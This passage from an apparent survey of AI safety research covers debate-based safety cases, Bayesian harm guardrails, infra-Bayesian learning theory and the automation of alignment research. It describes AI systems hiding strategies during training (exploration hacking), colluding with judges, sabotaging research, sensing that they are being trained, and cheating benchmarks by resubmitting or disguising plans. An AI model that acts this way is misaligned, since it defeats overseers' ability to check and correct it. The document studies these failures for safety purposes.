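The sensitivity ρ is the theorem's main restriction. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. That claim changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps and fails if any step fails, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims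 and using this kind of debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

If an argument is too sensitive, Bob can defeat it even when it is true. This makes the protocol less useful, but the protocol still does not reward false answers. Under the theorem's conditions, once neither side can do much better, Alice's answers are right with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small number that depends on how well the conditions hold. She can still give wrong answers to the remaining questions, and the theorem does not limit which ones.

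The first version of this theorem was wrong because it defined sensitivity using the probability of one subclaim given others, instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents an improved protocol for the same class of problems. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 helped write some of the proofs in the appendices of *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), and the human authors checked them.

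### Fallible judges

The judge's workload is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in theory, a judge can decide any problem within reach of debate by inspecting a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. It is less clear whether the judge will decide correctly.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments up to 2024. Debate made human and AI judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this benefit had not carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no such advantage. Most of the experiments used one set of reading-comprehension questions and debates with few levels of subclaims, so they hardly tested the conditions of the theorems. It remained unclear whether training reaches the best strategies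 and whether real arguments are too sensitive.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a newer experiment on judges' biases. The researchers had a language model write debate speeches from a fixed plan of facts, evidence and conclusions, with separate instructions about style, so they could change how a speech presented its case without changing the evidence. They concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate as a method for AI safety. Such biases are a serious problem for the theorems because a debater trained to win will learn to exploit any weakness that judges share.

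Repeating the debate does not solve this. The colour-blind woman's ten rounds are so effective because each uses a separate coin toss. An argument that exploits a bias shared by all the judges may win ten debates as easily as one. The UK AI Security Institute has also argued that debate does not yet handle correlated evidence.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters who follow the rules can still reveal, through the transcript, information they should not disclose. The protocols in these theorems reward correct answers but do not restrict what else a correct argument conveys.

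### What a debate safety case would have to show

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out how debate could support a safety case. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and is somewhat more capable than people. They focus mainly on the danger that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

One copy of the system advises the developers but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and produces a research paper. The paper then goes through several debates, and the developers use it only if it passes all of them. Afterwards they reset the data centre. While the system is in use, they keep training it on debates about its answers and actions.

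| Claim in the safety case | What mathematics could establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system has learned to debate almost as well as possible | Debaters this good exist and need a realistic amount of computation | Training has found them |
| Debaters this good are nearly always right | A debate gives nearly the same result as judging every branch of the argument | Judging every branch leads to the truth, and small errors don't change the result |
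| The error rate stays low in use | Limits on losses under continued training | The developers retrain often enough, on every copy |
| The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The chance of a given number of bad actions | Experts have found the possible routes to harm and how many bad actions each one takes |

The biggest gap is that a system might deliberately avoid a winning strategy during training, such as an argument it is hiding from people, so that the strategy is never reinforced. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to rule it out. One of their ideas is to use heuristic arguments like ARC's to estimate whether training stopped because the debaters were playing well or because they had failed to explore.

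Human judgement is another gap, because people cannot judge every debate and a trained model would usually imitate them. The developers would have to show that people make few systematic errors and that the model imitates them accurately and does not collude with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank. They also chose prover-estimator debate before it was published, and the first published version of its theorem contained the error described above. They consider the whole argument weak with current techniques.

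*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general because researchers tend to write them after development to justify deployment, whereas engineers in established industries use them to look for hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it covers training and continued use, but it works through only one danger in detail.

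### A low error rate and a single catastrophe

A theorem about debate can at best show that a system is wrong in a small share of cases. Whether this makes the system safe depends on how much damage one error can do. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to "low-stakes" settings, where an unacceptable outcome requires many bad actions. They give a bound on the total loss of roughly this form:

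```
total loss  ≲  D·k·√T + D·ε·T
```

D is the most damage one decision can do, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T is the total number of decisions, and ε is the error rate that remains after training. Both terms of the bound are proportional to D, so if one decision can cause an irreversible catastrophe, D is enormous and the bound gives no protection.

They describe the last step, from the error rate to the number of bad actions, as straightforward. But an average error rate does not show how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%, or an average of ten errors per run.

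| Bad actions needed in one run | Chance if errors are independent | Highest chance consistent with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| 20 | About 0.3% | 50% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

The last column describes a system that concentrates its errors in a few runs. It can behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take 100 bad actions in the tenth, and its average error rate will still be 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system may choose its errors to do the most harm, but they would also have to limit the number of errors within a single run, because a limit on the average does not.

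For high-stakes settings, they suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the system carries one out. They also hope that judges are less likely to miss severe errors, but they are far from confident in either idea. Retraining after the first bad action doesn't help if that action is irreversible, so the system must already behave well in situations that were not in its training.

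## Safety bounds from cautious Bayesian prediction and learning theory

If a single action could be catastrophic, its danger has to be estimated before it is taken. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), derives bounds on that danger from how a predictor learns. The predictor keeps many hypotheses about the world, and a guardrail blocks an action if its probability of causing harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. These hypotheses replace the single world model in guaranteed safe AI.

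### The most worried expert

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the expert who is right, but the committee will never underestimate the danger if it always acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member. Bengio wrote in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024) that ordinary training can settle on a single explanation of the data even though others are possible.

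A Bayesian predictor starts by giving each hypothesis a prior, which is a probability that the hypothesis is true. After each observation, it multiplies that number by the probability the hypothesis had given to what happened, then rescales all the numbers so that they add up to 1. The result is called the posterior. Suppose an AI system proposes to open a valve in a chemical plant, and the predictor has three hypotheses left:

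| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance that opening the valve causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works normally | 98.99% | 0.1% |
| A sensor is faulty | 1% | 5% |
| A pipe is blocked | 0.01% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.16%. A guardrail that permits only risks below 1% would allow the action based on this average but block it based on the highest estimate. If a pipe is blocked, the average understates the chance of harm by a factor of more than 500.

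The predictor can't take every hypothesis into account, because for almost any action, some hypothesis predicts disaster. It has to exclude hypotheses below a probability cutoff, and the cutoff must be low enough to keep the true hypothesis.

### A floor under the true hypothesis

Let p(z) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to an observation z, and let m(z) be the average probability that all the hypotheses give to it, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule for the true hypothesis is then:

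```
new posterior = old posterior · p(z) / m(z)
```

The true hypothesis loses plausibility only when something happens that the others, on average, considered more likely. This can happen by bad luck, but the truth cannot expect to lose much. To see why, take the inverse of the posterior, 1/posterior, and calculate its expected value after the next observation. Each z occurs with probability p(z), because the hypothesis is true:

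```
expected new inverse = Σ p(z) · (old inverse · m(z) / p(z))
                     = old inverse · Σ m(z)
                     ≤ old inverse
```

The sum covers every observation that the true hypothesis allows, and the probabilities m(z) add up to at most 1, so the inverse of the posterior is a supermartingale, like the certificate V for the machine under stress. If the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior, its inverse has grown to more than 1/δ times its starting value. The probability of this is at most the starting value divided by the value reached, as with the machine's chance of failure, so it is at most δ.

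Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1000, so the inverse of its posterior starts at 1,000. If δ, the allowed chance of failure, is 0.05, the floor for the posterior is 0.05 × 1/1000, or 0.00005, where the inverse is 20,000. With probability at least 95%, the posterior never falls below this floor, however long the predictor runs. As long as the posterior stays at or above the floor, a guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis with a posterior of at least 0.00005 never underestimates the chance of harm from any action. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result also covers data that the system's own actions affect.

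If the observations are independent and always come from the same distribution, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis tends to 1. Eventually, the guardrail needs only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes, and a system that learns from its own actions rarely gets such data.

### The cost of false alarms

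As many as 20,000 hypotheses can have a posterior of at least 0.00005 at the same time, and any one of them can block an action. More data will not always remove the false alarms. For example, one hypothesis might be that a pump is safe at every speed the operators have tried but will explode at the next speed up. The operators could refute this only by running the pump faster, which the guardrail forbids. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of six open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

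The floor would also be much lower in a realistic case. A common prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. A 100-bit hypothesis, about as long as a dozen typed characters, then has a prior of 2^-100 and a floor of about 4 × 10^-32. A full description of a power grid would be far longer. Nobody knows in advance how long the true hypothesis is, so whoever sets the cutoff has to guess.

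Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible yes-or-no features, and ten hidden bits determine which features add to the reward. The predictor therefore starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. The team ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

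With the plausibility cutoff near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With the cutoff near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate cutoffs, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate. The theorem's guarantee holds only for cutoffs of at most 1/1,024, the cautious end of this range. At high cutoffs, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

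Even with a guardrail that used the true hypothesis, the machine often exploded when the guardrail allowed a 10% risk per action. If each of 25 actions carries that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

### If the truth is missing or the posterior is inexact

The bound requires the true hypothesis to have a prior above zero. Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and gives each a prior of 50%. The coin is actually fair, and heads stands for harm. When tails outnumber heads by two, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the 10% hypothesis. The 90% hypothesis then has a posterior of 1.2%, below its floor of 2.5%, so the guardrail excludes it and puts the risk at 10% when it is really 50%. More tosses do not help, because such a predictor will almost surely swing forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis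 and near-certainty in the other, as Bengio and colleagues show.

The proof also assumes exact posteriors. A computer can calculate these for 1,024 hypotheses but not for all plausible theories of the world, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them. The theorem doesn't account for errors in these estimates. An error of 0.001 is 20 times the floor of 0.00005, so it could easily remove the true hypothesis from the list. An AI system that proposes actions might also learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

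Another difficulty is that the data show only recorded harm. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of such data can separate them. If the records later become inaccurate, the second hypothesis will fit the data better. However, a sufficiently low cutoff very probably keeps both hypotheses under consideration. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the initial attempt to tamper, before the records become inaccurate.

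### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero (2025), a non-profit for "safe-by-design" AI founded by Yoshua Bengio, announced its launch in June 2025. Its main project is the Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the world without having goals for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had proposed the system that February, partly as a safer tool than AI agents for research on more advanced AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase the system's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means to act.

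The fullest account of the theory is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). They argue that language models can pick up human drives by imitating human text, and that rewarding answers people like makes this worse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making a system honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

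The change to the data separates claims from facts. If a company's brochure calls a drug safe, the training data would record that the company made this claim, along with the date and source. The predictor has to model why the company made the claim, including the possibility that the drug really is safe. Users can then ask how likely the drug is to be safe instead of what a company would say about it. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion of the data must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

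The modified training objective never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A predictor could be accurate and still steer events. Suppose a number rises or falls by one at each step, and people react to published forecasts so that any forecast chance of a rise between 25% and 75% turns out to be correct. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above 10, and every forecast would be accurate.

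Bengio and colleagues want a property they call consequence invariance. In this example, an invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so it cannot steer towards 10 without steering equally towards −10. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They require this symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, and accept that the symmetry is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour.

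### What the 2026 theorem proves

The main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that, even with a guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit:

```
P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R
```

Randomly initialised predictors are first sorted into groups with about the same training loss, a measure of how far their predictions are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is therefore at most C · R, so the dangerous share of all the predictors is also at most C · R.

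How reassuring the bound is depends on C and R. If R is 10^-12, a C of 1,000 gives a bound of one in a billion, while a C of 10^12 gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues state that neither number can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

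They illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must make 10,000 dangerous misjudgements before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given misjudgement and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10^-20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. If the errors are correlated, as they were for the three safeguards that miss the same requests, R could be vastly larger. If one random predictor in a million tended to underrate this kind of harm, and that tendency caused all 10,000 misjudgements, R would be at least one in a million.

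R is also hard to measure. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so simple sampling would not find the relevant comparison group. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove the claim.

They offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the system becomes safe if a guardrail based on that posterior is adequate. Like the asymptotic guarantees in the guaranteed safe AI framework, this result gives no bound on the danger at deployment.

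The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, averaged over hypotheses, instead of the highest estimate from any plausible hypothesis, as in the 2024 paper. This avoids many false alarms and a difficult search at every decision, but it loses the 2024 guardrail's protection when the true hypothesis looks unlikely. In the chemical plant example, the average misses the blocked pipe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show whether the ideal posterior captures the relevant hazards.

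LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one of several safeguards, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

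The experiments LawZero proposed in July 2026 would test the theory's assumptions. An experiment already listed on LawZero's research page studied existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a text, either by switching off parts of the activity or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence it had been reading at the time. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered perfectly, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a model's activity during training, so a model might use this disturbance to recognise that it is being trained. The experiment does not show whether C or R is small.

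### Regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda tries to base AI alignment on a mathematical theory of agents that learn. A typical result in learning theory is a regret bound, which is an upper limit on how much expected reward an agent loses because it has to learn instead of knowing the best strategy from the start.

Suppose one lever pays £1 with probability 60% and another with probability 40%. An agent that pulls the worse lever 100 times before switching to the better one earns an expected £20 less than if it had pulled the better one throughout. This loss is called regret, and a regret bound limits it for every environment in a stated class. If the bound is 2√T pounds after T pulls, the average regret is at most 2p per pull after 10,000 pulls and 0.2p after a million, so in the long run the agent does almost as well per pull as if it had known the odds.

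A regret bound is useful for safety only if the agent can recover from its early mistakes. If one lever blows up the building, an agent that learns by trying each lever once will blow it up before the long-run guarantee applies. The bound also takes the reward as given, so an agent with low regret may still do harm if the reward leaves out something people care about.

### A world too large to be a hypothesis

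Many regret bounds, like the Bayesian oracle, assume realizability, meaning that the true world is one of the learner's hypotheses. Vinayak Pathak considers this assumption extremely unrealistic because the real world is so complex. A learner also cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the learner has, and the world contains other computers at least as powerful. Pathak is unsure how often this limit matters, because learning about something may not require simulating it exactly.

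In a 2021 interview with Filan, Kosoy presented infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, as a way to handle this problem. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For the coin, a hypothesis could be that the chance of heads is between 10% and 90% and may change from toss to toss. This set includes the fair coin, which the two-hypothesis predictor left out.

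A hypothesis can also leave most of the world unspecified. For example, it can require every second digit of a sequence to be 0 and allow any digits in between, even ones from a process too complex for the learner to represent. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) proved that a forecaster with a list of such partial hypotheses can learn any of them that the observations satisfy. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the full theory generalises these partial hypotheses further, to objects called infradistributions.

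An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward across a set of probability distributions. Suppose plan A has an expected reward between 20 and 100, and plan B between 45 and 55. An agent that compared the midpoints would choose A, but an infra-Bayesian agent chooses B because its expected reward is at least 45. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best guarantee the true set allows. If that guarantee is 45 per round, a good regret bound ensures that the agent's average reward is eventually close to 45 or higher, even if an adversary picks a distribution from the set in every round.

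This solves the problem of the missing hypothesis only if some set on the learner's list contains the true world. A wider set is more likely to contain it but gives a weaker guarantee. In the coin example, the agent assumes the worst case, a 90% chance of harm. It therefore avoids the mistaken figure of 10% but overestimates the real risk, which is 50%.

### How far the infra-Bayesian results reach

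Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm for a version of the lever problem in which each lever has an unknown set of distributions. The paper proves an upper bound on the algorithm's regret, as well as lower bounds. In *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, Kosoy notes that the regret depends on geometric properties of the sets that have no counterpart in the classical theory. Learning about sets can therefore be harder than one would expect from the number of unknown quantities alone.

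Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended a very general theory of regret from single distributions to sets of distributions. They improved on the best earlier bounds for a version of the lever problem and for reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. One kind of hypothesis in the paper recommends an action for each state, sets a lower limit on that action's average outcome, and predicts nothing about the other actions. An agent can use such a hypothesis without modelling every action it might take.

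These theorems are proved, but Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency, so the algorithm behind their bounds may take too long to run. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage over standard methods in worst-case performance, which infra-Bayesian agents are designed to optimise.

The settings also exclude the irreversible mistakes that matter most for safety. In the lever problem, pulling one lever does not change what the others will do later. The earlier reinforcement learning work that Appel and Kosoy improved on divides the agent's experience into episodes and resets the environment after each one. But a language model with access to a company's computers cannot undo the deletion of the only copy of a database.

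## Why unproven research becomes harder to trust as AI does more of it

Even the strongest guarantees for AI systems depend on claims that somebody has to judge, for example that a world model is accurate or that training does not favour dangerous predictors. Human researchers have made most of these judgements so far, but AI companies are starting to give alignment research to AI systems. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system while sincerely believing it is safe, even if the AI systems that did the research never tried to deceive anyone.

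### Each generation assesses the next

In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps establish that the next one is safe. Agent 0 and a team of people study Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then does a larger share of the research on Agent 2.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with an assessment that looks convincing but contains a serious, unnoticed error. Such an error would also affect later generations, because Agent 1 goes on to produce the evidence about Agent 2. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that Agent 0 could sabotage this research. They also set aside the possibility that the team could find no way to make Agent 1 safe, since the team would then at least know that it had failed.

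Whether people notice an error depends on the task. "Crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while "fuzzy" tasks don't. People may still judge a fuzzy task well. For example, nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photo, but people rarely disagree about whether there is one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

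Bowkis and colleagues think safety assessments involve at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the real danger. They must also combine many such results, whose errors may be related.

Scientists usually correct bad judgements eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime, but an overconfident safety assessment can lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI system before anyone finds the error, and there may be no chance to try again.

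### Why AI research may be harder to review

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has these problems too, so their case depends on reasons to expect more undetected errors when AI does the research.

The most important reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval. If a reviewer cannot distinguish sound research from research with a well-hidden flaw, training rewards both equally. It will remove the flaws that the reviewer notices, but it may replace them with either sound work or flaws that the reviewer misses, and rejections would fall in both cases.

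AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers who know about this mistake can easily check for it, so some unfamiliar errors should become less dangerous with experience. But models can also detect much subtler clues, such as signs of who wrote a text, and people may miss these even when looking for them.

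Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same errors. Suppose ten papers conclude that Agent 1 is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 5% chance that this theory is false in a way that hides scheming, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten papers would miss scheming. Even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct, an assessment that treats the ten as independent will be far too confident.

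AI agents can write more papers than people can read carefully, and reviewers in a hurry catch fewer mistakes. An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, but people would then have to trust its choice. Errors will spread further once agents design the measures of success, because all later research that optimises a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

Finally, a method for making superintelligence safe may depend on arguments that no person can follow. This is the most speculative of the reasons, and it matters less for arguments that someone can formalise, because a proof checker can check the steps.

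### Research that people can test and research they can only discuss

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can check a large part of alignment research fairly well. He sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves | Making a model agree less often with users' mistakes |
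| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether weak supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities |
| "Conceptual research" | They think and argue about it | Working out which threats a safety case has to cover |

Research is conceptual in this sense if nobody can test it before having to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, since disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics tend to persist.

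He expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. AI systems could therefore do much of it, including research on how to review conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve evaluation, because poor evaluation holds back the automation of many other jobs.

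The more judgement experimental work requires, the less justified this optimism is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even in automated red teaming, where one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in another, someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith accepts that combining experimental results into a safety case is partly conceptual work. So even if AI systems did every experiment well, people could be left with a safety argument they cannot test.

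Reviewers also know less about an AI system's intentions than about a colleague's. They usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to find the right answer, and this makes up for some weaknesses in the review. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. A superintelligence could easily invent one, so the same story would be much weaker evidence.

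### Plausible plans that do not work

The researcher John Wentworth thinks the most likely route to disaster is "slop", AI output that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Abram Demski quotes and develops this argument in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). In this scenario, a company asks an early AI system how to make a superintelligence safe, and the system produces a plausible plan that does not work. The safety team cannot test the plan without building the superintelligence, so it fails to notice the problem, and the company goes ahead.

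Demski had seen something similar when he asked language models for new proofs. Early models produced obvious nonsense. Claude 3.5 was the first to fool him for a while, and he needed even longer to find the errors in proofs by OpenAI's o1. Often, one step assumed what the proof was meant to establish. He worries that training may make arguments convincing faster than it makes them correct. Claude 3.5 and o1 date from 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics.

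A commenter objected that an AI that produces slop works badly, so its ideas for improving AI should fail too. Demski replied that people can quickly test whether such an idea has the intended immediate effect and discard it if it does not. Long-term effects are harder to check, so ideas that seem to work at first can cause trouble later. The commenter also argued that people can convince themselves of bad safety plans without AI slop. That is true, but it makes reliable review more important, whether people or AIs write the plans.

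### The effect of weaker review, with invented numbers

Suppose that 10% of the proposals from AI researchers are sound. Reviewers accept 90% of the sound proposals and 5% of the flawed ones, so their false acceptance rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 proposals, they accept 90 sound ones and 45 flawed ones, so 67% of the accepted proposals are sound.

| False acceptance rate | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
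|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |

With a false acceptance rate of 30%, the reviewers still reject most of the flawed work, but three-quarters of what they accept is flawed.

Better research can make up for weaker review. If 40% of proposals are sound, the share of accepted proposals that are sound is again 67%, even with a false acceptance rate of 30%. Automation therefore makes accepted research less trustworthy only if the decline in review outweighs any improvement in the research.

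A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the original 67% to 97% if the two made their errors independently. If the second reviewer missed exactly the same flaws as the first, the figure would stay at 67%. So it matters whether an AI reviewer shares its weights with the AI researcher.

Repeated attempts can defeat even a strict review. With a false acceptance rate of only 1%, the chance that at least one of 500 flawed proposals passes is

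```
1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993
```

or more than 99%. If a team keeps asking for solutions to a problem that its AI system cannot solve, and stops at the first one that passes review, it will almost certainly end up with a flawed one. The calculation assumes that each proposal has a separate 1% chance. Resubmitting the same flaw to a perfectly consistent reviewer would achieve nothing, but an AI system can vary its proposals until it finds a flaw that the reviewer always misses.

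### Why a proof checker resists this search

A sound proof checker never accepts a proof of a false theorem, no matter how many attempts it checks, so people can let AI systems search as hard as they like. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave language models 492 open mathematical conjectures formalised in Lean, with safeguards against cheating. The models resolved 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt.

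The search can still exploit a bug in the checker, like the one in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. If the checker is sound, the search can exploit only what the checker does not examine, such as a specification that permits the wrong result or a world model that leaves out a danger. Suppose an AI system also writes the specifications, and human reviewers approve 1% of the bad ones. After 500 bad specifications, the chance that they have approved at least one is again above 99%. People can avoid this problem by writing the specification beforehand and keeping it fixed. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had to prove a statement already in Lean's library.

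People also have to decide whether a theorem is worth having. Adamczewski calls the mathematical significance of the conjectures uncertain and thinks most had received little attention. In safety research, an AI system could produce many correct theorems that have little to do with the danger. Readers of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts likewise had to judge what the formal statements meant.

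Demski relies on proof checkers too. A colleague predicted that a later model's proofs would contain flaws so subtle that only a team of mathematicians could find them. Demski answered that he would ask the model for a machine-checkable version and count the proof as a failure if the model could not supply one. Nobody can ask for a machine-checkable proof that a set of experiments shows a model to be honest, because nobody has stated that claim formally.

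### Automated research with a score to improve

The strongest results for automated alignment research come from problems people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

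For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one in a training run of about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. A method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

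They also ran tests that the agents had not been optimising for. For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the original model on a hidden benchmark. A selected method for each fault also did better in almost all of the open-ended conversations with an auditing tool called Petri, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

This counts against a strong version of the argument about optimisation. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and could easily have found one that only exploited the benchmarks, but the winning methods also improved behaviour that the benchmarks did not measure. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalised.

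Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not test and revise an idea, while the agents could do so repeatedly. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

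Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score, a real attempt to beat a review by repetition. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because the model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

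In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. This resembles the plan to have each generation of models help make the next one safe. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit score is weaker evidence than the hidden benchmarks, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit.

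Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that people can already measure. For other faults, they cite Bowkis and colleagues. If nobody knows about a fault, there is no benchmark for it, so the agents have no score to improve.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

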